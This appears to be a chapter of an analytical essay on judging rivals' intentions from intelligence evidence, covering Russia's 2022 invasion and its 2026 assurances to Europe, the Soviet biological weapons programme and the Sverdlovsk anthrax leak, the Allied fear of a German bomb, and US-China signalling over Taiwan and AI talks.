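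### Signs of invasion rather than pressure

Most of what satellites showed in late 2021 was consistent with both a planned invasion and an attempt to frighten Ukraine and NATO into concessions. The signs in the table were more useful for telling the two apart.

| Sign | When Western services or the public saw it | How likely if Moscow wanted only concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Secret planning by a small group | Summer 2021, in secret | Possible as a contingency, but secret plans put no pressure on anyone |
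| Extra money for operations and reserves | By autumn 2021, in secret | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Blood and other medical supplies near the border | Public in late January 2022 | Possible as a display |
| Field hospitals and a pontoon bridge in Belarus | Mid-February | Possible as a display or as part of the exercise |
| Troops kept in Belarus after the exercise | 20 February | Possible, but increasingly expensive |
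| Units leaving camp for positions near the border | The last ten days | Hard to sustain for long |

Hot Air (2022) quotes a Post report in which Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, recalled that Russia had sharply increased funding for contingency operations and reserve forces while leaving its pandemic response short of money. Moscow had not meant anyone to see this, so it was hard to explain as a bluff, as were the small German preparations of June 1941.

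Medical preparations were weaker evidence of a coming invasion than they seem. The EU's foreign policy chief had also reported field hospitals with the Russian force in April 2021, and that force did not attack. Blood supplies were a better sign, since refrigerated red cells keep for only about six weeks and donors have to replace them. But a bluffing government could be willing to waste some blood, and a Ukrainian deputy defence minister dismissed the American report about blood supplies when it appeared. The evidence that Russia would invade became strong when several of these signs continued together past the dates Moscow had given for their end.

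Soldiers in winter camps lose fitness and morale, and their vehicles need repair, so by the third week of February Putin had to use the army soon or bring much of it home. Ukraine had formally asked Russia, under European security rules, to explain its troop movements, which gave Putin a way to calm fears. Russia did not reply by the deadline, although it could easily have answered honestly if the troops had been exercising.

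### Publishing the intelligence

From November 2021 the Biden administration took the unusual step of briefing allies widely on its secret intelligence and then releasing much of it to the public. In early December the press reported details of a planned Russian force of 175,000. Britain named people whom it said Moscow wanted to put in charge in Kyiv, and in February Washington described a Russian scheme to film a fake Ukrainian attack using corpses. One intelligence officer told the BBC that he would have a highly classified paper on his desk one day and see it in the news the next.

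Publishing intelligence can lose an agency its source, because the other side learns that it has a leak. Jones (2026), in a monograph on American intelligence sharing, describes how the administration weighed this risk against what it hoped to achieve. The agencies therefore released conclusions without showing how they knew, the same problem that had troubled Paris. Commercial satellite images helped because anyone could compare them with the official claims.

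People could also stop believing repeated warnings. In January Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called predictions of an invasion "hysteria". American officials had mentioned 16 February as a possible date for the attack, and Russian officials mocked them when the day passed without one. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that critics had invoked the boy who cried wolf. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade and would do so within days (Michigan Public, 2022).

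The release did not stop the war. Officials involved say it disrupted Russian plans and made the Western response quicker and more united. They are judging their own work, but the claim about unity is plausible. A staged atrocity would have been harder to expose afterwards, and few Western governments accepted Moscow's description of the invasion as defensive.

### The forecast Washington got wrong

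American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Putin would attack, but they expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two. In October, The Intercept (2022) reported that the CIA had been preparing to help a Ukrainian insurgency after a Russian victory, and that the administration had secretly moved some of its intelligence personnel out of the country. A former senior official told the site that the agency "got it completely wrong". Ukrainian forces had held Kyiv, and Russia had withdrawn from around the city at the end of March.

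The mistaken belief that Kyiv would fall in two weeks may even have helped the Americans predict the invasion, because it made it easy to see why Putin would try to take the city. French analysts understood better how heavy the losses would be, so they found it harder to believe that anyone would start the war. France dismissed its head of military intelligence that spring for failing to see what Russia was planning.

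### The offer of a written guarantee

The war in Ukraine was still going on in December 2026, and Moscow was telling the rest of Europe that it had nothing to fear. On 27 November 2025 a journalist asked Putin about an American peace plan that included a Russian promise not to attack Europe. In *Press Conference Following State Visit to Kyrgyzstan*, Putin (2025) called the idea of such an attack ridiculous but said of a formal promise, "let's do it, no problem". He suggested that people who warned of a Russian attack were serving arms companies or trying to win votes.

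Five days later, Putin said that Russia did not intend to fight European countries but was "ready right now" if they started a war (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). He repeated the denial several times in September 2026. His aide said Putin had made it to President Donald Trump by telephone (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Putin assured Trump that Russia is not planning to attack Europe*, 2026). On 25 September, Putin told reporters that Russia was not preparing for "any kind of hostilities with Europe" (Arab News, *Russia not preparing for conflict with Europe, Putin says*).

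After the false denials of 2022 these deserve very little weight, but they are not signs of an attack either.

Putting the promise in writing would add little by itself, since Russia had given Ukraine a written assurance in 1994. Russia also risked little by making the offer, because the Kremlin was then refusing to discuss the plan with anyone except the Trump administration, according to Euronews (2025). European governments could test the offer by asking for terms that would hinder an attacker, such as limits on troops and missiles near the Baltic states, with inspectors to check them. Putin has said he would formalise the promise in any way the Europeans see fit, so a refusal would cast doubt on it. But Russia would surely demand similar limits on NATO, and the Baltic countries are too small to defend themselves without allied forces nearby.

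The assurance also doesn't cover the stationing of European troops in Ukraine, which could easily happen. In Meduza's *Putin says Moscow has no intention of threatening Europe* (2026), Putin denies any threat and then warns that such troops "would mean war with Russia". Britain and France signed a declaration early in 2026 that they intended to station troops there after a peace agreement. If they did, Moscow could attack those troops and claim it had kept its word.

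The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia not preparing for war with Europe, Putin claims* (2026) reports that Putin also accused the Baltic states of violating the rights of Russian-speakers when he made this claim. He had justified force against Ukraine partly by a need to protect Russian-speakers there. But Moscow has made this complaint about the Baltic states since the 1990s, mostly without acting on it, so repeating it is weak evidence that Russia plans to attack them.

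### Restructuring, production and sabotage

Russia has meanwhile been changing its armed forces in ways that worry its neighbours. In 2024 it re-created the Leningrad Military District, which faces Finland and the Baltic states, and Putin ordered the army to grow to 1.5 million soldiers. Moscow presents these changes as a response to Finland joining NATO in 2023, which more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. Finland joined because Russia had invaded Ukraine, so Russia started this round, but each side can honestly cite the other's actions, as one would expect in a security dilemma.

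Russia's arms production can be read in the same two ways. UNN's *NATO warned of an intensification of Russian missile and drone attacks* (2026) quotes a senior NATO official who said in early December that Russia was making more missiles than ever and could now stockpile some of them. Russia had also fired over 65,000 missiles and drones at Ukraine since January. It could use a stockpile to attack NATO later or to bomb Ukrainian power stations next winter.

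Sabotage is different because it already harms European countries. In early August 2026 airport staff at Leipzig found a drone carrying military-grade explosives, and an American defence official told CNN that the drone belonged to a Russian intelligence service. German authorities say Russia had planned the attack for months. According to UA.News' *Russian intelligence has identified targets for a series of sabotage attacks*, Norway's security police have warned that Russian agents picked out defence and energy sites there for possible sabotage in 2027, though the agents may not have decided to strike. If the officials are right about Leipzig, Putin's denial of "any kind of hostilities" was false when he made it.

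Analysts disagree about where this is leading. Glynn (2026), in *The Russian Military Campaign Against Europe*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, argues that the attacks are a coordinated series of military campaigns. But Russia has a reason to sabotage European factories and railways even if it never means to fight NATO, because they supply the Ukrainian army. The sabotage shows that Moscow is willing to hurt European countries, but it is much weaker evidence that Moscow would send troops into one.

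### What Western services expected in 2026

Officials' public statements in 2026 about a possible Russian attack on NATO differed in the kind of attack they meant and how soon it might come. CP24's *U.S. intel assesses Putin could launch attack aimed at testing NATO unity* (2026), a CNN report of 7 August, describes American assessments that Putin might try a limited attack on an ally "within the next few years", particularly if he cannot find a face-saving way out of Ukraine. On 27 August a senior EU official said that European agencies saw no sign of a planned attack, according to The Straits Times' *No signs Russia prepping military attack on NATO countries, says EU official* (2026). Both could be right, because the Americans were describing what Putin might choose later, while the EU official was describing what Russia was preparing at the time.

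In September the warnings became more urgent. Ynetnews' *European intelligence chiefs warn Russia could test NATO within months* (2026) reports that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament Russia might test NATO in the coming months. President Emmanuel Macron called the Polish warnings well-founded and summoned French party leaders to discuss them, a marked change from 2022. Michal Koudelka, head of the Czech security service, told The Guardian that an escalation could come in "months, not years" and might include a limited incursion. The head of the security service in Latvia, which borders Russia, saw no indications of an imminent attack but did see preparations for "more decisive" action in Europe. An Estonian official complained of panic on social media.

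On 24 September the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Assessment of the threat from Russia* (2026) gave the most precise public judgement, finding a "low but growing" risk of a limited attack on one or more NATO countries bordering Russia, possibly within months. It called an invasion highly unlikely. It judged that Russia would probably attack only if it expected NATO members not to respond together. It described a limited attack as a desperate move, meant to divide the alliance and draw resources away from Ukraine.

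The Danish service also restated three estimates from February 2025 that journalists often quote without their conditions. Russia could be ready for a local war against a neighbour in about six months, a regional war around the Baltic in about two years and a large-scale European war in about five. These periods start only if the war in Ukraine ends or freezes. The estimates also assume that Russia rearms faster than the West and believes the United States will not help. They describe what Russia could do and are not forecasts that it will attack.

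Later assessments were calmer. The head of British defence intelligence said in November that he was fairly confident Russia "does not actively seek war with Nato", and that he most feared a miscalculation. He spoke in the same week that three Russian cruise missiles crashed in Poland, according to The National's *UK spy chief sees European miscalculation as likeliest cause of conflict* (2026). On 2 December the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that a senior NATO official still considered a conventional attack in the next year unlikely. The official added that the Kremlin had gone to war before with bad intelligence and too few troops.

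### The case for doubting an attack

Sceptics point first to the state of the Russian army. NATO estimates that it lost about 450,000 soldiers in 2026 and recruited about 415,000. UA.News' *NATO predicts that the war in Ukraine will continue next year* (2026) puts the Russian advance at about one square kilometre a day, at which rate capturing the rest of Donbas could take another three or four years. An army in that condition would be in a great deal of trouble if it attacked an alliance that includes the United States. Sceptics can also say that intelligence chiefs have learned from 2022 that they are much more likely to lose their jobs for missing an attack than for warning of one that never comes.

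Those who doubted in 2022 that Russia would invade also said that an invasion would be irrational and the forces too small. But at that time over 150,000 troops stood on the border. In August 2026, European officials told Bloomberg that they had no evidence of preparations for a conventional attack on NATO or any Baltic state, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Europe sees no evidence Russia will attack NATO, report says* (2026). The Danish service thinks an invasion would take at least six months to prepare, and that even a smaller ground operation would probably need a months-long build-up that Russia would struggle to hide.

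How much the absence of visible preparations should reassure anyone depends on the kind of attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a minister sees a 5% chance of an invasion in the next six months. Western intelligence services would detect preparations 90% of the time if Russia planned to invade, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it did not. If they see nothing, the chance of an invasion falls to about 0.6%. Suppose the minister also sees a 5% chance of a few missile or drone strikes, but the services would detect preparations for these only 15% of the time. With the same rate of false alarms, seeing nothing lowers the chance only to 4.7%. The sceptics therefore have a strong case that Russia will not invade, but a much weaker one that it will not carry out a limited strike, which it might also blame on jammed or Ukrainian drones.

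Their case against an invasion also depends on the war in Ukraine continuing. A ceasefire would free Russian troops, though the NATO official thought the army would then need several years to recover. Europe is using the time to rearm, but that may worry Moscow. The Danish service believes Russian leaders expect Europe to become a growing military threat by 2030, and that Putin could decide the years before then are his best chance to change Europe's security order by force. Before the First World War, German leaders reasoned similarly about the strength they expected Russia's army to reach by 1917.

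## Hidden weapons research: Soviet biology and the German bomb

Weapons research is much easier to hide than a troop buildup, because it takes place indoors and often has a civilian purpose too. In 2021 anyone with access to commercial satellite pictures could watch Russian tanks gathering near Ukraine. But a microbiologist who grows anthrax bacteria may be working on a vaccine or a weapon, with largely the same equipment. Governments have both underestimated and overestimated their rivals' weapons research. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme for nearly two decades while denying that it existed, and Western governments underestimated it. In the Second World War, the Allies raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was not seriously trying to build one.

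### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, outlawed developing, making and stockpiling the weapons but allowed defensive work, such as vaccine research.

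According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. If he is right, Moscow had already decided to break the promise when it signed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 1 from secret weapons if it isn't caught and loses 4 if it is. It then benefits from signing and cheating as long as the chance of getting caught is below one in five. Regular inspections might push the chance above that, as the 1987 missile treaty's inspections probably did. Without inspections, only accidents, spies and defectors could expose a cheater. An honest government would sign too, so the signature gave rivals almost no information about whether a government would cheat.

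### A drug company run by the General Staff

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for biotechnology and medicines. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), it actually reported to a directorate of the military General Staff. The Soviet Union already had a large industry producing drugs and food supplements from microbes, so more institutes with fermentation tanks did not look strange.

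Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Some factories were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. *Biological Weapons*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the staff at 25,000 to 32,000 but counts fewer laboratories.

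The cover worked partly because some of it was true. The same page describes Biopreparat's staff as split roughly evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes, so a visitor could have met many people who really were working on medicines. One institute in Leningrad nominally developed vaccines and crop protection, but The Guardian (2001) reported that it also had orders to refine the production of a deadlier strain of plague.

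Even some of the programme's promoters seem to have cared more about biology than weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to win over the Soviet leadership, wanted his country to catch up in genetics. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas, who repeats the remark, says it may be apocryphal. If Ovchinnikov thought this way, knowing his motives would have falsely reassured a foreign government, because the generals who received the results wanted weapons.

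### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials said the victims had bought meat from infected animals on the private market. American intelligence analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. The analysts concluded that the site had accidentally released anthrax spores into the air.

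Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, examined the evidence on the government's behalf in 1980 and was not convinced. He met some of the Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and arranged for a group of them to speak in the United States in 1988. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published that September, Meselson (1988) called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. Several American medical scientists who attended the talks also found the doctors' case plausible but wanted more evidence.

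Those who believed the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had respectable reasons. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and a Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks there between 1956 and 1968. In 1927, 27 people in another Soviet city had died of it, probably after eating sausage. Soviet doctors showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines and traced the infection to a 29-ton batch of badly sterilised bone meal sold as animal feed. An American scientist living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson also had reason to distrust the intelligence agencies, having helped discredit their claim that Soviet allies were spraying a poison known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia.

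But most of this evidence either came from the Soviet government or was about as likely to appear after a leak as after an outbreak caused by meat.

| Evidence | If people ate infected meat | If spores leaked from the military site |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep and cattle died near the city | Expected | Expected if the wind carried spores over farms |
| Victims had fever, vomiting and stomach pain | Expected | Also possible, because the toxin spreads through the body |
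| Leaflets warned against uninspected meat | Expected | Expected as part of a cover story |
| Decontamination trucks surrounded the military site | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site | Very unlikely | Expected |

Nobody outside the Soviet Union had the evidence in the last row until Moscow let Meselson's team visit in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, interviews with relatives, and a list of the dead drawn up to compensate their families. The Soviet doctors had said that about 70% of patients lived in the south of the city and the rest elsewhere, which seemed to fit an outbreak caused by bad meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) instead mapped where people had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

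Of the 66 patients whose whereabouts investigators could establish, 60 had been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Most of the 60 lived or worked there, but five were men from elsewhere who had attended military reserve classes inside the strip that week. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April, but hardly ever during the rest of the month. The leak also killed the animals that the Soviet account presented as the cause of the outbreak.

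American intelligence was therefore right about the source. But because people went on dying for weeks, its analysts wrongly thought some victims must have eaten contaminated meat. Researchers later rediscovered experiments from the 1950s showing that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness. Meselson was right that the American case had gaps, but he gave too much credit to the Soviet account, even though Soviet officials controlled the evidence.

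Even proof of a leak did not show that Moscow had broken the convention, since a laboratory testing vaccines also keeps anthrax. Meselson's team estimated that the site had released between a few milligrams and about a gram, an amount consistent with defensive research. American weapons specialists thought the site must have released pounds. Western governments needed somebody who had worked in the laboratories to tell them what the work was for.

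### Defectors and denials

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat's size and its attempts to engineer more dangerous germs. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to show that Soviet officials knew what he could reveal and argued about how to respond. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. The earlier denials had made it harder for officials to disclose even part of the truth.

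The American and British ambassadors protested privately about the Soviet biological weapons programme on 14 May 1990. The next day a senior official sent Gorbachev a selective account of it. In August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

Gorbachev and Shevardnadze were giving true assurances about Europe in the same period. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the illegal biological weapons programme while denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role unclear before the letter of May 1990, but after it he could hardly claim not to know about the programme. The Soviet troop withdrawals were good evidence that Moscow did not plan to invade western Europe, but they were not evidence that it was telling the truth about its laboratories.

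Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and in early 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to President Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. In May Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak, said publicly that the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. A second senior defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek, left that autumn and added much more detail.

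The defectors could offer only informed guesses about why the leadership wanted the weapons or how it planned to use them because, according to Zilinskas, Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know. Outsiders still disagree about basic facts, such as the means of delivery. The Federation of American Scientists' page lists long-range missiles, whereas Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile.

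The admission did not last either. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators let the talks fail. Under Vladimir Putin, officials again say that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The three main military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

### Soviet doubts about Nixon

Moscow wrongly believed that the United States still had a biological weapons programme, or at least told its scientists so. Reporters watched the United States destroy its biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, but complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that KGB officers had assured them the American programme was continuing. The usual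 explanation was that Washington had moved the research into universities and private companies.

Touring an empty laboratory could not disprove that. American agencies had also encouraged the suspicion. Until 1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to send Moscow false reports that a secret programme continued, apparently without telling the White House. Leitenberg found nothing in the later Soviet documents to show whether these reports affected policy. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials knew the American programme had ended but did not necessarily tell their subordinates. The supposed American threat may therefore have been partly an excuse for a project that Soviet generals and scientists already wanted.

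### The bomb Germany did not build

The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb was more clearly sincere. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It also said that the son of Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official who would stall the Soviet ambassador in June 1941, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments.

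Later signs were also worrying. Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and HistoryNet notes that it had begun uranium research two years before the United States. It quickly rebuilt a damaged plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for ordinary uranium to sustain a chain reaction in a reactor. It also appointed several leading scientists to the university at Strasbourg, in annexed France, and ordered nuclear equipment for them.

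Germany was only trying to build a small experimental reactor, but a country building a bomb might also do all these things. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never organised a large industrial programme. The American army had taken charge of the Allied project only that summer, and it built most of its huge plants after the Germans had made their decision. Germany had no reason to announce this decision, and the Allies would not have believed the announcement.

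General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, sent a team of soldiers and scientists called the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing armies. It reached Strasbourg in November 1944. The captured physicists would not talk, but their papers convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023) describes documents showing that German scientists had needed a "certificate of urgency" to buy two slide rules. A government in a hurry to build a bomb would not ration slide rules, and nobody would fill in such a form to mislead a foreign army, so this was an index in Jervis's sense.

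Groves wrote that the papers tended to confirm that "the Germans are now behind us", but he did not slow down. There was some reason to keep checking, because most of the uranium ore and many of the scientists were still in Germany, and the mission did not remove the last doubts until the spring of 1945. But the project no longer depended on the German threat. In September 1944, two months before the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The project had spent vast sums that its leaders would have to justify, and some of them were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of 1944 when he learned there wasn't one, but very few of his colleagues did the same.

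Starting the project was a reasonable response to a mistaken fear. If facing a Nazi bomb without having one would have been 50 times as bad as building one needlessly, the rule given earlier justifies building once the chance of a German bomb exceeds about 2%. In 1942 no one who read the evidence carefully could have put the chance lower than that. After Strasbourg it was probably below 2%, and the project needed a different justification. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

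### What gives research away

Secrecy can reveal a project. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, but he could not tell from the missing articles how large the project was or how close it was to success.

Materials and buildings reveal more about a weapons program's size, though how much depends on the weapon. An atomic bomb required tons of uranium and factories employing tens of thousands of people, so finding no such factories in Germany was real evidence that no bomb was near. A biological weapon can begin with a sample in a freezer, and an ordinary drug factory can often produce it, so failing to find a suspicious factory in the Soviet Union proved very little.

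The remaining sources, insiders and their papers, settled both questions, but only years later. Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the convention took effect, and Alsos reached Strasbourg about two years after Germany had ruled out a large programme. A government that waits for such evidence will probably continue its own research in the meantime.

A rival that has stopped its research also has trouble proving it. Because a single hidden laboratory would be enough to show cheating, the rival would have to let inspectors into every place where one might be. A government with other military secrets will hesitate to do that, even if it has nothing to hide about the weapon in question.

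## The United States and China: Taiwan and AI

Outsiders can see most of China's preparations for a possible war over Taiwan, but they argue about the purpose. They can see much less of the work on artificial intelligence (AI). Throughout 2026, Chinese and American leaders exchanged warm assurances while both countries strengthened their forces, chip supplies and partnerships.

### Beijing's promise of peaceful reunification

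China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people that the Communist Party has never ruled. Beijing calls its policy "peaceful reunification" but refuses to rule out force. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". Beijing itself decides when they are exhausted, so it could invade without breaking its word.

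In policy papers of 1993 and 2000, China promised not to send troops or administrators to Taiwan after reunification, but a third paper, in August 2022, left this promise out. The promise was easy to repeat, and a government hoping to win over the Taiwanese had a reason to do so, so the omission is more informative than another repetition would have been. But it may only mean that, after the crackdown in Hong Kong, Chinese leaders no longer expected anyone in Taiwan to believe them.

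China has acquired equipment for landing an army. Photographs from early 2025 show new barges that lower legs to the seabed and link up into a long pier, so that ferries can unload tanks where there is no harbour. The barges are good evidence that Beijing wants the option of invading, because they would do little to defend China. But a government that hoped to frighten Taiwan into negotiating would also want them.

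Chinese forces have held large exercises around Taiwan since August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In December 2025 they practised blockading its main ports, less than a fortnight after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, had already called such manoeuvres rehearsals. Their timing suggests that some are also protests. The exercises make it harder to detect an attack in advance, because China could use an exercise as cover, as Egypt did in 1973.

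In September 2025 RUSI, a British think tank, published an analysis of leaked documents in which Russia agreed to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion. Russia has not promised to fight alongside China over Taiwan, but help with parachute landings has a more specific military use than a joint statement of friendship.

### Washington's assurances and deployments

The United States has recognised Beijing as the government of China since 1979. American law also provides for arms sales to Taiwan, and Washington usually avoids saying whether it would fight for the island. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier presidents had said the same, and Beijing wants the stronger word "oppose". Global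 Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and the White House had not yet published its own account when journalists reported on the meeting.

Trump's actions involved a little more sacrifice. NCAFP (2026), an American foreign-policy group, wrote in May that he had held back new export controls and delayed shows of support for Taiwan that would annoy Xi. Yet he could impose the controls and resume the shows of support at any time. The group also thought both governments valued the truce because it gave them time to prepare for the next round of competition, China by replacing American technology and the United States by finding other sources of rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. A government would accept such a truce whether it wanted lasting peace or a stronger position from which to compete later.

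American and allied forces have also moved closer to Taiwan. Since April 2024 the US Army has kept a launcher in the northern Philippines whose missiles can reach the Chinese mainland, and Japan is placing missile units on its south-western islands. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use force. These steps make an invasion riskier, but they may also convince Beijing that its chances of gaining control of Taiwan are shrinking, which could make it less willing to wait.

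Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that a threat deters only if the other side expects to be safe when it complies. Beijing must therefore believe that Washington will not use Chinese restraint to make Taiwan's separation permanent. It is difficult for Washington to give that assurance while selling Taiwan weapons, but selling fewer would weaken the threat.

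### Able, ordered to be ready, or decided

The year 2027 appears in many warnings about Taiwan, and the people who use it often mean different things.

| Claim about China | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Able to invade | The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 |
| Ordered to be ready | William Burns, then CIA director, said in February 2023 that Xi had told his forces to be ready by 2027 |
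| Decided to invade | American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not then plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable |

These can all be true. Burns warned that an order to be ready was not a decision to attack. Other officials have sometimes been less careful. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said in May 2025 that the threat "could be imminent". That November Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, said China was speeding up its preparations to take Taiwan by force, with 2027 as the target. He was asking for an extra $40 billion for defence, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, but Taiwan would also suffer most if he understated it.

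Independent specialists have been more doubtful about China's ability to invade. In a survey published in January 2024 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, only 27% of American experts and 17% of Taiwanese experts thought China could do so at that time. Far more (91% and 63%) thought it could impose a quarantine, in which its coast guard would control shipping to the island. An invasion fleet would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of water, and preparations on that scale would probably be visible well in advance. A quarantine could begin with ships already at sea, so a lack of visible preparation is much less reassuring about a quarantine than about an invasion.

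The Pentagon's wording describes what China expects, and Chinese leaders could be wrong, as Putin was about Ukraine. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. Losing experienced commanders ought to make war less likely in the near term, but Sadat also dismissed a war minister before he attacked Israel. Generals who have watched their colleagues disappear may also hesitate to tell Xi that his army is not ready, much as Stalin's officials hesitated to contradict him.

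### What each government says about AI

The Trump administration set a goal of unchallenged global technological dominance in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Trump has since repeatedly rejected limits on AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in Shenzhen but added that AI had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful".

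Three days after the American plan appeared, China published its own plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump rejected global rules.

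China's statements sound more cooperative, but China gives up little by making them. United Nations rules would constrain the country in the lead, and China has many friends in the organisation. It hasn't offered to stop training more powerful systems. The American position reveals a bit more. A freeze normally favours whoever is ahead, as the Kaiser noticed in 1906, so Washington is refusing something that might preserve its lead. It may doubt that anyone could check Chinese compliance, or it may want a bigger lead, and neither reason would reassure Beijing.

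### The dialogue announced in September 2026

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls, and the talks achieved little. Later that year Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026.

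The first session took place that September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to "AI" and uses "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage limits what the two countries may build.

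On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who leads for Washington, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

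The next session was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (The China–US AI Dialogue Begins), but it is unclear whether it took place. Press coverage of the chip dispute in the first days of December does not mention it, though journalists could easily have left out a routine meeting.

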